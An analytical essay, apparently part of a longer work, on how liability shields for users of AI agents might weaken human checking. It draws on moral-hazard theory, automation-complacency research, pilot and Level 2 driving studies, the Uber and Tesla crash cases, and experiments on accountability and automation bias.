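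In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, if nobody is liable, the expert is restrained only by reputation, which includes her concern for the people she might harm. By contrast, a user who bears all the harm herself makes the same choices with or without liability. A firm whose agent can delete the firm's own database is close to this case.

The reviewer's incentives differ from the company's. She wouldn't have to pay the customer $1,000, and the company pays for the time she spends checking. If she expects a missed error to cost her a $300 bonus, she has more at stake than the company does under an 80% indemnity, which leaves it with $200 to pay. A liability shield affects her only through her managers. Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how his work on incentives moved from narrow models of pay for performance to employees with several tasks and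 firms that rely heavily on non-financial instruments. If the reviewer's bonus also depends on how fast she clears the queue, she has a reason to skim that is unrelated to liability.

### Why not leave the whole loss with the user?

If checking stops when the user's share gets too low, lawmakers could simply keep the share at 100%. The theory of moral hazard explains why this has a price. Two papers from 1979 did much to establish it. (In this literature, the "agent" is the person whose effort matters, here the human user, and the "principal" is whoever sets the terms.)

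Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, distinguishes insurers who observe a customer's care from those who do not. An insurer who observes care can charge more to a firm that leaves its agent unchecked, while one who does not has to rely on devices such as deductibles. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, studies hidden effort more generally. He points out that if the person making the effort is indifferent to risk, having that person bear the whole outcome solves the problem. The difficulty arises because most people dislike risk and would pay to get rid of it.

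The case for a shield is therefore stronger for some users than for others. A phone company that makes thousands of edits a day can treat errors as a running cost. It needs little protection from risk, so shielding it would reduce checking for little benefit. One bad return could ruin the bookkeeper, so protection is worth far more to her. If she has savings to lose, it is also more likely to change how much she checks.

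Economic theory holds that a contract should take account of every signal that reveals something about effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard this as the most robust result in the literature. Review logs are such a signal, though an imperfect one, so an indemnity that pays the same whether or not the logs show any review ignores useful evidence.

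*The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) shows that effort need not vary smoothly with the terms of an insurance policy, or even always in the same direction. In the $8 example, the checking inequality implies that a user stops checking once their share of liability falls below 25%. A small change in liability near that threshold can therefore have a large effect, while a much larger change that doesn't cross it has none. An experiment in that setting that compared full liability with half liability would find no effect, but it would not show what immunity does.

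Doctors typically have almost complete malpractice cover, although in theory policies should leave part of the loss with the doctor, and careful doctors should not need insurance at all where only negligence makes them liable. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, argues that even careful doctors want protection because courts make mistakes about negligence. If doctors paid part of each claim themselves, their insurers would have less reason to defend them in court. The same problem could arise with AI agents, since courts have little experience of how much supervision an agent needs. A deductible meant to keep users alert might then leave careful users with a weaker defence.

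### Shielding only the careful

Under the *residual liability* rule that Guerra and colleagues propose, an operator whose negligence causes an accident pays for it, and a victim who was the only negligent party bears the loss. If both took due care, the manufacturer pays, even if the product had no defect. Their examples are physical machines, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, but their argument doesn't depend on the machines being physical.

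In the phone company example, with an error rate of 1%, due care means checking, because a check costs $2 and prevents $8 of harm. If the company checks, it spends $2 per edit, and the vendor pays for the errors that a careful reviewer misses, which average another $2 per edit. If the company doesn't check, it saves $2 per edit but becomes liable for all the errors, which average $10 per edit. So it checks, even though it never has to compensate a customer as long as it does. An ordinary indemnity weakens the reason to check as it becomes more generous, but this shield doesn't, because a user who stops checking loses it.

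The manufacturer pays for the remaining accidents because it can do the most to prevent them. Courts cannot tell how much safety research is enough, so they can seldom find a manufacturer negligent for doing too little. A manufacturer that has to pay will keep investing until an extra dollar of research prevents only a dollar of harm. It will also build the cost of future accidents into the price. In a competitive market, the safer product is then the cheaper one, and buyers choose it even if they know nothing about safety. Research also reduces the need for human care. In the model, doubling research halves both the expected loss and the benefit of any extra care by the operator.

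One side effect is overuse, because careful users pay nothing for the accidents that still happen. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to correct this by charging for use. The phone company's vendor, for example, could add $2 to the price of each edit.

The rule's most serious weakness is that it works only if a court can tell who was careful, and some forms of vigilance leave no trace. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a driver looking in the rear-view mirror. They accept Shavell's theorem that only the party who bears the residual loss has a reason to take such precautions, because everyone else only has to meet the standard a court can verify. Their rule moves the residual loss away from the user. The phone company would therefore want its reviewer to open all the edits, which the log records, but would have little reason to care whether she reads them.

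A manufacturer can avoid paying by proving that the operator was careless, so it has a reason to build in black-box recorders and decision logs. An AI agent's vendor could similarly record how long each edit stayed on the screen. That would expose a reviewer who approves forty edits in a minute, but not one who looks at each edit for twenty seconds while thinking about something else.

Guerra and colleagues also say that the rule's efficiency does not depend on the operator's wealth. That seems too strong. If the bookkeeper with $1,000 to lose skips the check, she faces $2 in expected damages per return, which equals the cost of the check. A bookkeeper with less to lose would skip it. They leave users' dislike of risk, imperfect markets and imperfect information about care to later research, and they acknowledge that the rule is not yet used anywhere.

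De Chiara and colleagues analyse a cruder version, in which users escape liability by showing that they checked. Users then check too much, and some check only to pass on the liability, even when the result could not change their decision. If the AI is so accurate that users don't check, the developer owes nothing and has no reason to improve it. Defining due care by costs and benefits avoids both problems. For example, if the agent makes only one error in 500 and each does $1,000 of harm, the phone company could skip the check without losing its shield, and the vendor would be liable.

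Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, extends residual liability to anyone who controls a risk that the injurer and the victim cannot. In one of his examples, ordinary law already gives a swimming pool's operator a reason to repair a faulty diving board. If the operator also had to pay for accidents that were nobody's fault, it would look for other ways to make the pool safe. It would also watch the swimmers, because it would not have to pay if it could prove they were careless. For AI agents, a comparable third party might be the bank an agent uses to send money, which could require confirmation of large transfers. Parisi and Luppi, in *The Multiplication Effect of Third-Party Liability*, develop the idea that one rule can in this way give all three parties a reason to take care.

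Parisi calls the arrangement second-best. He assumes that the third party's spending on safety matters more than how often the others engage in the risky activity. If the main danger is that companies delegate too much to agents, and nobody can charge them for the extra risk, leaving the residual loss with the companies might do more good.

### Careless drivers around careful cars

People can also become less careful because someone else is more careful. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models roads that human drivers share with fully self-driving cars. A lawmaker sets a standard of care for each group, and a manufacturer decides how good its cars' sensors will be. Drivers then choose how carefully to drive, weighing the effort against their share of the expected crash losses. That share depends on how careful each side was.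 If the standards are equal, a driver who is half as careful as the self-driving car pays two-thirds of the loss.

In the main simulation, drivers take less care around self-driving cars than around each other. Their care falls as the share of self-driving cars rises to about 70%, then recovers slightly. The liability rule stays the same throughout, and drivers relax because the other car has become better at avoiding crashes, much as a user checks less when an agent makes fewer errors. The total crash rate still falls because the self-driving cars prevent more crashes than the drivers' reduced care adds.

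In the simulations, changing the liability rule changes how carefully people drive. In one, the standard for self-driving cars is five times that for drivers, so a driver who is as careful as the car pays a sixth of the loss. Drivers then take little care, no matter how common self-driving cars are. When the ratio is reversed, the same driver would pay five-sixths, and drivers are more careful. Crashes can also increase if the manufacturer cares mostly about saving money on sensors. Its cars then drive badly, and although humans compensate by driving more carefully, crashes rise until self-driving cars make up about 40% of traffic.

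The directions of these effects are more informative than their sizes. Di and colleagues chose their parameters partly to ensure that the equations had a single solution, and they seem to have made an arithmetic error in their calibration, since 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents is a rate of about 0.008, not 0.08. More importantly, a person driving near a self-driving car is not supervising it. Di and colleagues left Level 2 and Level 3 cars out of the model because, they explain, modelling them requires a deep understanding of how humans interact with machines.

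### Is attention something users can choose?

All these models assume that people choose to be attentive when the benefit to them justifies the effort. Much of checking does work this way. The phone company decides how many reviewers to hire and how many edits each must clear, and a reviewer decides whether to open an edit. But she may not be able to choose whether she notices a wrong account number on the four-hundredth edit of the day. Even people whose own lives are at stake become inattentive. American investigators blamed the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 partly on the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

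The inequality can account for such lapses through the share of errors a check catches, rather than the user's share of the harm. If months of clean edits have dulled the reviewer so much that she catches 20% of errors instead of 80%, her check prevents only $2 of harm at an error rate of 1%, which is exactly what it costs. Almost any shield would now lead the company to stop checking, but society would lose nothing on balance, because the savings would equal the added harm. The loss occurred earlier, when her attention faded while the company was fully liable.

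Misplaced trust can lead a user to skip checks even without a liability shield. A self-employed user might believe that an agent errs once in 500 times when it errs once in 100. With $1,000 at stake each time, she thinks a check is worth $1.60 and skips it, although it would have prevented $8 of harm. Since she already skips the check, a shield cannot make her check less. Making her pay 25% more than the harm she causes would, in theory, be enough to make her check. But if she believes that the agent never errs, no penalty will work, because she expects never to pay it.

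Galasso and Luo recognise that drivers may find it harder to concentrate when they are not actively driving, but they want users to remain liable while AI still needs substantial supervision. They argue that liability also affects what people do beforehand. Users can get training, hospitals can reorganise operating rooms and work schedules, and buyers can demand products that are safer and easier to use.

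This is a good argument even if people can't make themselves concentrate harder. Imagine that the phone company's reviewers catch only 40% of errors, and that a better review screen would raise this to 80% for an extra 50 cents per edit. With the old screen, a $2 check prevents $4 of harm, so checking pays only if the company bears at least half of the harm. With the new one, a $2.50 check prevents $8, so a share of just over 31% is enough. Good tools can therefore keep checking worthwhile under a larger liability shield. But a company with a share below 31% would not pay for the screen or the checks, even if its reviewers were willing to pay close attention.

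## Measure how well people watch automation when they are fully liable

How much a liability shield can reduce vigilance depends partly on how well people watch without one. The phone company's reviewer has a lot of vigilance to lose if she catches nine wrong edits in ten while the company is fully liable, but hardly any if she catches one in ten. Much of the evidence on this baseline comes from pilots and drivers supervising automation, who have more at stake than an office worker. A pilot who misses something can lose her licence or be killed. The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road throughout, is responsible for what the car does, and would be in the car if it crashed.

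### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the machine decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator can, she can't check its decisions as it makes them, only whether the results look acceptable. She also gets out of practice and loses her feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Her skills have therefore declined by the time something goes wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual.

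Even an operator who has kept her skills has trouble monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, which began with radar monitoring in the 1940s, and concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She calls this "impossible", which is a little strong, since performance in such experiments declines rather than stops. She would leave the monitoring to automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Liability can motivate operators to watch, but on her account even highly motivated people have this problem.

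Bainbridge calls monitoring one of the worst types of job because "it is very boring but very responsible". She notes that plants often made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators did more when nobody was watching them, so we can't assume that people always relax once they no longer have to answer to anyone.

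Ten years later Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured the effect directly. They had 40 people fly a simple PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the one that switched.

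The constant routine dulled attention even though its reliability was not always high. A machine's predictability may therefore lull people as much as its quality does, and a mediocre AI agent that errs at a steady rate might produce complacency too. In another version of the experiment, where monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The competing work explains the gap between the two versions, and legal liability cannot, because nobody in either version was liable for anything.

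Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, builds a general account on results like these. People have limited attention, and they shift it from things that seldom need it to things that constantly do. Complacency and automation bias both result from giving too little attention to information that would show the machine is wrong. Experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure the problem. On this account, the reviewer at the phone company becomes careless without deciding to, because she has a growing queue to deal with every minute and almost never has to deal with a lawsuit.

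Motivation probably helps people stay vigilant to some degree. Laboratory work on attention suggests that people who are more interested in a task, and more motivated to do it well, lose less performance when their minds wander. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. That may well be true, but a reviewer whose attention is already imperfect can still become less attentive.

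### What airline pilots miss

In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a burned-out indicator light and did not notice that their airliner was slowly descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by assigning one pilot to fly and the other to monitor. In 2013 an airliner crashed in San Francisco after slowing to an unsafe speed on its approach. None of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed, although the speed was on an instrument directly in front of them.

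Because of these accidents, Casner and Schooler (2015) asked in *Vigilance impossible* whether something is wrong with the monitoring job itself. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, in a full-motion simulator at NASA. The monitoring pilot had to call out as the aircraft neared each assigned altitude, a routine duty on every flight. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, about a quarter. Only one pilot made every callout, although an experimenter sat behind them the whole time.

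Interruptions caused many of the missed callouts. Pilots made 42% of the callouts that came due while they were doing something else, such as talking to air traffic control or adjusting a system, compared with 82% when nothing else was going on. Casner and Schooler found no decline in performance over the course of a watch, but the watches averaged only 16.5 minutes and other duties kept interrupting them, so the study could hardly test Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

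That leaves the 18% of callouts that pilots missed when they had nothing else to do. About every two minutes, the experimenter asked them what they were thinking about, and 36% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight. During an approach, air traffic control issues altitudes one at a time, with pauses in between, and the pilots tended to let their minds wander when it would not affect their monitoring, seemingly by choice. During an arrival, the altitudes come one after another without pauses, but the pilots' minds wandered anyway and they missed callouts.

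This suggests that people can partly control their inattention, which matters for liability. When they could, pilots let their minds wander at times when it mattered little. A stronger incentive might improve that timing further, but it would do less to reduce the mind-wandering that happened when there was no good time for it.

An earlier experiment separates the effect of automation from the effect of the flight going well. In Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in flight* (2014), 18 Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York and chose how much of the descent to automate. With more automation, they thought less about the task in front of them (27% of answers instead of 50%) and more about the flight ahead (56% instead of 29%), which is what automation is meant to achieve. Thoughts unrelated to the flight were about equally common at both levels of automation, but they varied with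 how well the flight was going. Pilots who were on course to meet their altitude and speed targets reported them 21% of the time, compared with 7% for pilots who were missing their targets. The pilots had the same amount to lose in both situations, and the difference is what we would expect from complacency, although the sample was small, with eight answers from each pilot.

Eye-tracking in simulators also shows that pilots monitor basic flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, far more than the indicators showing what the automation is currently set to do. They frequently fail to notice when it changes mode by itself. Sometimes they look at the right indicator without working out what it means for the aircraft, which is why *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns that a glance does not prove awareness or understanding. Poor displays and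 gaps in pilots' knowledge of the automation contribute to these failures, and threatening pilots with bigger penalties would correct neither.

According to UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a press release about the 2015 experiment, people may be inherently bad at watching computers work and are unlikely to improve however carefully employers select or train them. But the figures give some reason for hope, because the same pilots did almost twice as well when nothing competed for their attention, and an employer can often arrange that without finding better people.

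A simulator puts nobody's licence or life at risk, so pilots may miss fewer callouts on real flights. But the pilots in the simulator knew they were being recorded, which may have made them more vigilant. The crashes show that pilots can fail to monitor even when their own lives depend on it, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What drivers do once the car steers

Studies of drivers observe people on real roads, where they are legally responsible for their driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American non-profit, has run several trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which volunteers drove a borrowed Level 2 car for a month while cameras recorded them.

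In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in the centre of its lane at a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. At first the drivers were about as engaged with the system on as with it off. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS first announced, in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), that they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, but corrected the figures after discovering errors in how the researchers had coded the video.

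Ratios like these can look large when the starting rate is low, and the trial had only ten drivers. But the same Volvos also offered adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. When drivers used it alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually, and this changed little over the month. So getting used to an unfamiliar car does not seem to be the whole explanation, although few of the ten kept using cruise control by itself once they knew Pilot Assist.

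*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) applied the same analysis to 29 drivers of the S90 in three groups. The first group drove before two software updates, the second after an update to the steering, and the third after a further update to the car's attention reminders. All three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was highly distracted throughout. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that its drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they were using the system.

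That last figure often needs correcting because it describes only the nine drivers in the third group, not all 29. The researchers also recruited those nine differently, choosing people who drove a lot on highways, where the system works best. These drivers may have come to trust it within days, which an analysis that splits the month in half could not show, or they may have been inclined to multitask anyway. The newer reminders did not keep them attentive, but IIHS could not say whether the software made any difference.

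### A study that points the other way

All these comparisons with manual driving have a weakness because drivers decide when to turn the system on. They may prefer to use it on a clear, empty highway, where they would be more tempted to pick up a phone anyway.

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. They lent each of 30 Utah commuters one of five Level 2 models for six to eight weeks and told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. The researchers could then compare automated driving with both the manual driving that people chose and the manual driving they were told to do. The people who coded the video worked with tape over the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on.

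The two comparisons gave different results. Drivers using automation texted and did other things more, and showed more signs of fatigue, than when they chose to drive manually. Compared with when they were told to drive manually, the only activity that was significantly more common was listening to the radio, which Cooper and colleagues do not consider much of a danger. The results probably differ because drivers switched the automation off in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, and also put their phones away. Comparing automated driving only with those stretches would therefore wrongly attribute to automation behaviour that is due to easier driving conditions.

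This is the strongest evidence against the usual view of Level 2 cars, and it may explain part of the difference between manual and assisted driving in the Volvo trials. It also raises a doubt about the growth in distraction over time. Cooper's drivers used their smartphones more each week, whether the automation was on or off. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, perhaps because the cameras were new, and that low start may explain most of its later increase.

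The study does not show that automation leaves attention intact. The researchers accepted only drivers with no at-fault accidents in the past two years, who were probably a careful group, and 30 drivers may be too few to establish a real difference. They recorded what drivers did with their phones and radios, but not how well they followed the traffic. One measure did get worse as the weeks went on. Drivers who received warnings from the car about their hands or eyes received more of them, up to nearly two a minute for some, and treated them as a nuisance to silence by touching the wheel.

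None of these trials was large enough to show whether any of this causes more crashes. A glance at a phone is less dangerous when the car keeps itself in its lane. But IIHS reported in 2020 that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed safety benefits from adding lane centring comparable to those that cruise control may bring. Lower vigilance might have cancelled out any benefit from better steering, or the benefit might have been small to begin with.

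### Drivers learn what the car checks

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined those warnings more closely in the Tesla trial, in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Model 3 for a month. The version of Autopilot they used monitored attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it flashed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, louder alarms followed, and finally the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

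The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 alerts, roughly one every three miles. That number overstates their inattention, because in about half the cases they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. The change over time is more informative. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders rose from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that escalated beyond the first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

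| Around first-stage reminders | Change from week 1 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Time with both hands off the wheel | Up 33 percentage points |
| Time looking away from both the road and the display | Up 9 points |
| Time spent on activities unrelated to driving | Up 9 points |
| Delay before letting go of the wheel again after a reminder | Down by about a second |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it did something unpleasant. They took more breaks from driving but kept them short. Mueller and colleagues call these breaks "windows of opportunity". In about 3% of the alerts, the driver moved the wheel with a knee or another body part instead of a hand.

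Even the most stubborn drivers responded to the penalty of losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip. Four drivers were responsible for all 16 lockouts, and one of them for 12. Nine lockouts happened in the first week and only one in the last. A lockout is trivial next to prison or death, but it followed the offence within seconds and the driver could be nearly certain of it, whereas a driver can look at a phone hundreds of times without incurring any legal liability. Incentives evidently can change what people do with automation, though in this trial they mostly changed how people dealt with the alarm.

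The researchers analysed behaviour only in the seconds around alerts, so we don't know whether the drivers became less attentive over whole trips. With 14 drivers, a few individuals can shift the averages, as the lockouts show. The trial also didn't compare Autopilot with manual driving.

Mistaken confidence may partly explain this. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers believed that the things they were not supposed to do were safer with the system on than off.

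The system's design also matters, even when the driver's legal position stays the same. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford and Nissan systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections, while the General Motors and Tesla systems in the survey stop steering. The owners watched a video, filmed from the driver's seat, of a car passing a pickup whose trailer was weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of the systems that stay on were 48% less likely than the others to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel.

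Each pair of brands included one system that allows hands-free driving and one that does not, so this difference alone probably doesn't explain the result. Owners of the less tolerant systems tended to believe, wrongly, that theirs stayed on too. IIHS suggests that people become reluctant to intervene if they have to reactivate the system every time. Owners may not drive the way they say they do in a survey, but the phone company could still learn from their answers. If correcting one edit means restarting the agent's whole task, its reviewer may let doubtful edits pass, whoever is liable.

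### Who has paid when the watching failed

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was employed to sit behind the wheel and intervene. Vasquez had been looking down, and police concluded that a television programme was streaming on her phone. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

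Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. Yet Uber had designed the job that Vasquez failed to do. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major American transport accidents, named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for overseeing its safety drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its managers seldom reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its drivers.

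Criminal liability therefore fell on the person with the least power to change the conditions that produce complacency. Putting her phone away would have helped, but she could not have assigned herself a colleague. The law can make a firm arrange its monitoring better only if the firm has something to lose, and the settlement was probably the main legal cost this firm faced for the death.

The crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla* happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed her and badly injured him. McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial.

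In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

The verdict does not let drivers leave responsibility to the manufacturer, although it is sometimes read that way. The jury held Tesla liable in addition to McGee, and his share was twice Tesla's. McGee had every legal reason to watch the road in 2019, but he told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way. That trust made him hard to deter with any penalty, as it would a user who thinks that an AI agent never errs.

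Two crashes can't show how well liability works in general, because they leave out the safety drivers who looked up in time. Some of those drivers may have looked up because they were afraid of being prosecuted like Vasquez.

### How much a shield could still take away

Full legal responsibility does not prevent complacency. Ordinary drivers became less attentive in the Volvo and Tesla trials even though their legal duties stayed the same, and professional pilots have missed clear warnings when their own lives were at stake. We should therefore expect users to watch their AI agents imperfectly even if they remain liable for what the agents do.

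The trials don't show that a shield would be harmless, because none of them had a group without liability. The researchers recorded the inattention that remained after whatever effect liability had. People also speed even though they can be fined, but few would conclude that abolishing the fines would leave speeds the same.

Vigilance could also fall much further. The pilots made three-quarters of their callouts, and even the most distracted Volvo group seems to have been free of visible distractions most of the time. These measures differ from each other and from the share of errors a person catches. Suppose the phone company's reviewer catches 75% of wrong edits, so 25% get through. If a shield lowers her rate to 50%, twice as many errors reach customers, and if she stops checking altogether, four times as many do. If a reviewer who catches only 20% stopped checking, the number would rise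 by just a quarter.

"Full liability" also needs qualifying for drivers, because most carry insurance that pays the people they injure and so shields them from much of the civil cost. They still risk prosecution, a lost licence, higher premiums and their own injuries. The car trials therefore measure drivers' attention when they are partly shielded by insurance but still face these other risks.

Drivers would face the same physical danger even if they were immune from every lawsuit, so the results from driving may not carry over to AI agents. A bookkeeper whose agent files tax returns is in no physical danger, and liability to clients may be a large part of what she has to lose, along with her reputation. Removing that liability could therefore affect her more than it would affect a driver.

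The effect should also depend on which part of a user's checking is voluntary. Cooper's drivers switched the automation off when traffic was heavy, the pilots saved some of their daydreaming for quiet moments, and the Tesla drivers adjusted to the lockout within weeks. People evidently have a good deal of control over when they pay attention, and a shield could quickly change how they use it. To measure how much accountability for the result affects those decisions, researchers have to vary that accountability.

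## Test whether making people answerable makes them check

If having to answer for mistakes keeps people attentive, those who expect to answer for them should check more than those who don't. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s by telling some participants that they will have to account for how they work with an automated aid. The experiments varied whether people expected questions or a reward, or were reminded of their duties, but nobody faced a lawsuit. The prospect of answering for results helped students in two experiments but had no significant effect on airline pilots, and reminders of duty have had little detectable effect.

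### Students who expected to answer for their results

Much of this research uses a simplified cockpit on a desktop computer. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the task. Students use a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target and press a button whenever a gauge enters its red zone or their aircraft passes a marked point on a map. An automated aid announces most of these events. Six times in 100 it fails to announce an event, and a student who misses the event as a result makes an *omission error*. Another six times it gives an instruction that the gauges or the map contradict, and a student who follows it makes a *commission error*.

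In one experiment with 80 students, half had the aid. They knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. They still missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid, and followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

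In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not help. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, add that the students who benefited learned before they started that they would be held accountable, and that they verified the aid's advice more.

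So accountability seems to direct people's attention to whatever they expect to answer for. If the phone company's managers ask the reviewer only how many edits she cleared, holding her strictly to account for that number may not make her do any extra checking.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated this difference. Both aids erred far more often than an agent that gets one edit in 100 wrong, so accountability might help the reviewer less, since she has to stay alert for a rare mistake.

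### Pilots who already felt answerable

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, tested the same idea on professional pilots in simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But a later look at the data found that pilots who *felt* accountable for their performance checked the automation more.

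*Imposed accountability* means that someone else has told people they will have to answer for what they do. *Felt accountability* is people's own belief that they must answer for what they do, even if only to themselves. Experimenters can randomly assign imposed accountability, but they can only ask people about felt accountability, so evidence about it is harder to interpret. For example, a conscientious pilot may feel more accountable and also check more, even if feeling accountable doesn't cause the pilot to check.

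Other studies found the same association. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that people in two samples who perceived themselves as accountable showed less automation bias in a simulated cockpit. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). These correlations are strong for a questionnaire, but the students answered it after the task, and someone who had noticed herself obeying the aid might well describe this as handing over responsibility.

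Accountability worked on students but not on pilots. A plausible explanation is that the pilots already had plenty of it, while students taking part for course credit started with almost none. Airlines test pilots regularly, regulators can take away their licences, and they learn in training that they answer for the flight.

If this is right, the result for pilots is weak evidence about liability shields, because a shield takes accountability away. Removing accountability might change behavior a lot even if adding more to people who already have plenty changes nothing. But if felt accountability comes mainly from character and professional training, a shield could leave it largely intact, at least at first. An experienced bookkeeper, for example, might go on checking tax returns out of professional habit. The experiment with pilots cannot distinguish these possibilities, since it did not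 remove any of the pilots' existing accountability.

### Telling people that checking is their job

Many employers and vendors simply tell users to review an AI's output. This gives users a *responsibility*, meaning a duty to do a task. Kupfer and colleagues distinguish this from accountability.

Skitka tested the duty to verify by itself on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. A third group also had to verify the instructions, but first heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

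| What students learned | Wrong instructions obeyed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could verify | 3.84 |
| They must verify | 3.31 |
| They must verify, and how people go wrong with automated aids | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a statistically significant difference. The duty to verify may have had some effect, but with about 32 crews in each group, a gap of half an error could easily be chance. None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages did not help either, nor did adding a second crew member, though the experimenters had also given the co-pilots arithmetic problems to solve.

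Kupfer and colleagues combined a duty with an expected justification. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine that they worked in human resources and to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers planted three errors in its ratings for each job. For example, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages, so the software could record fairly well who was checking.

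A control group received only basic information about the dashboard. Another group also read that similar systems make errors, so participants should check all relevant information. The responsibility group instead read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The warning about errors led to more checking, but the researchers were surprised to find that the message about responsibility did not.

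The responsibility group scored 3.5 on a five-point question about responsibility, compared with 2.6 in the control group, but this may not mean that its members felt more responsible. They were asked whether they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible under the data protection law, which the researchers had mentioned only to them, so their higher score may partly reflect their memory of the instructions. The experiment may also have missed an increase in checking, because with about 31 people per group it could reliably detect only a large difference between two groups, roughly 0.7 standard deviations.

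Still, the warning about errors and Skitka's explanation both worked on groups of the same size. People learned something from each about how errors arise, which gave them a reason to doubt the machine. A reviewer who is told only that she has a duty to check doesn't learn whether she is likely to find an error.
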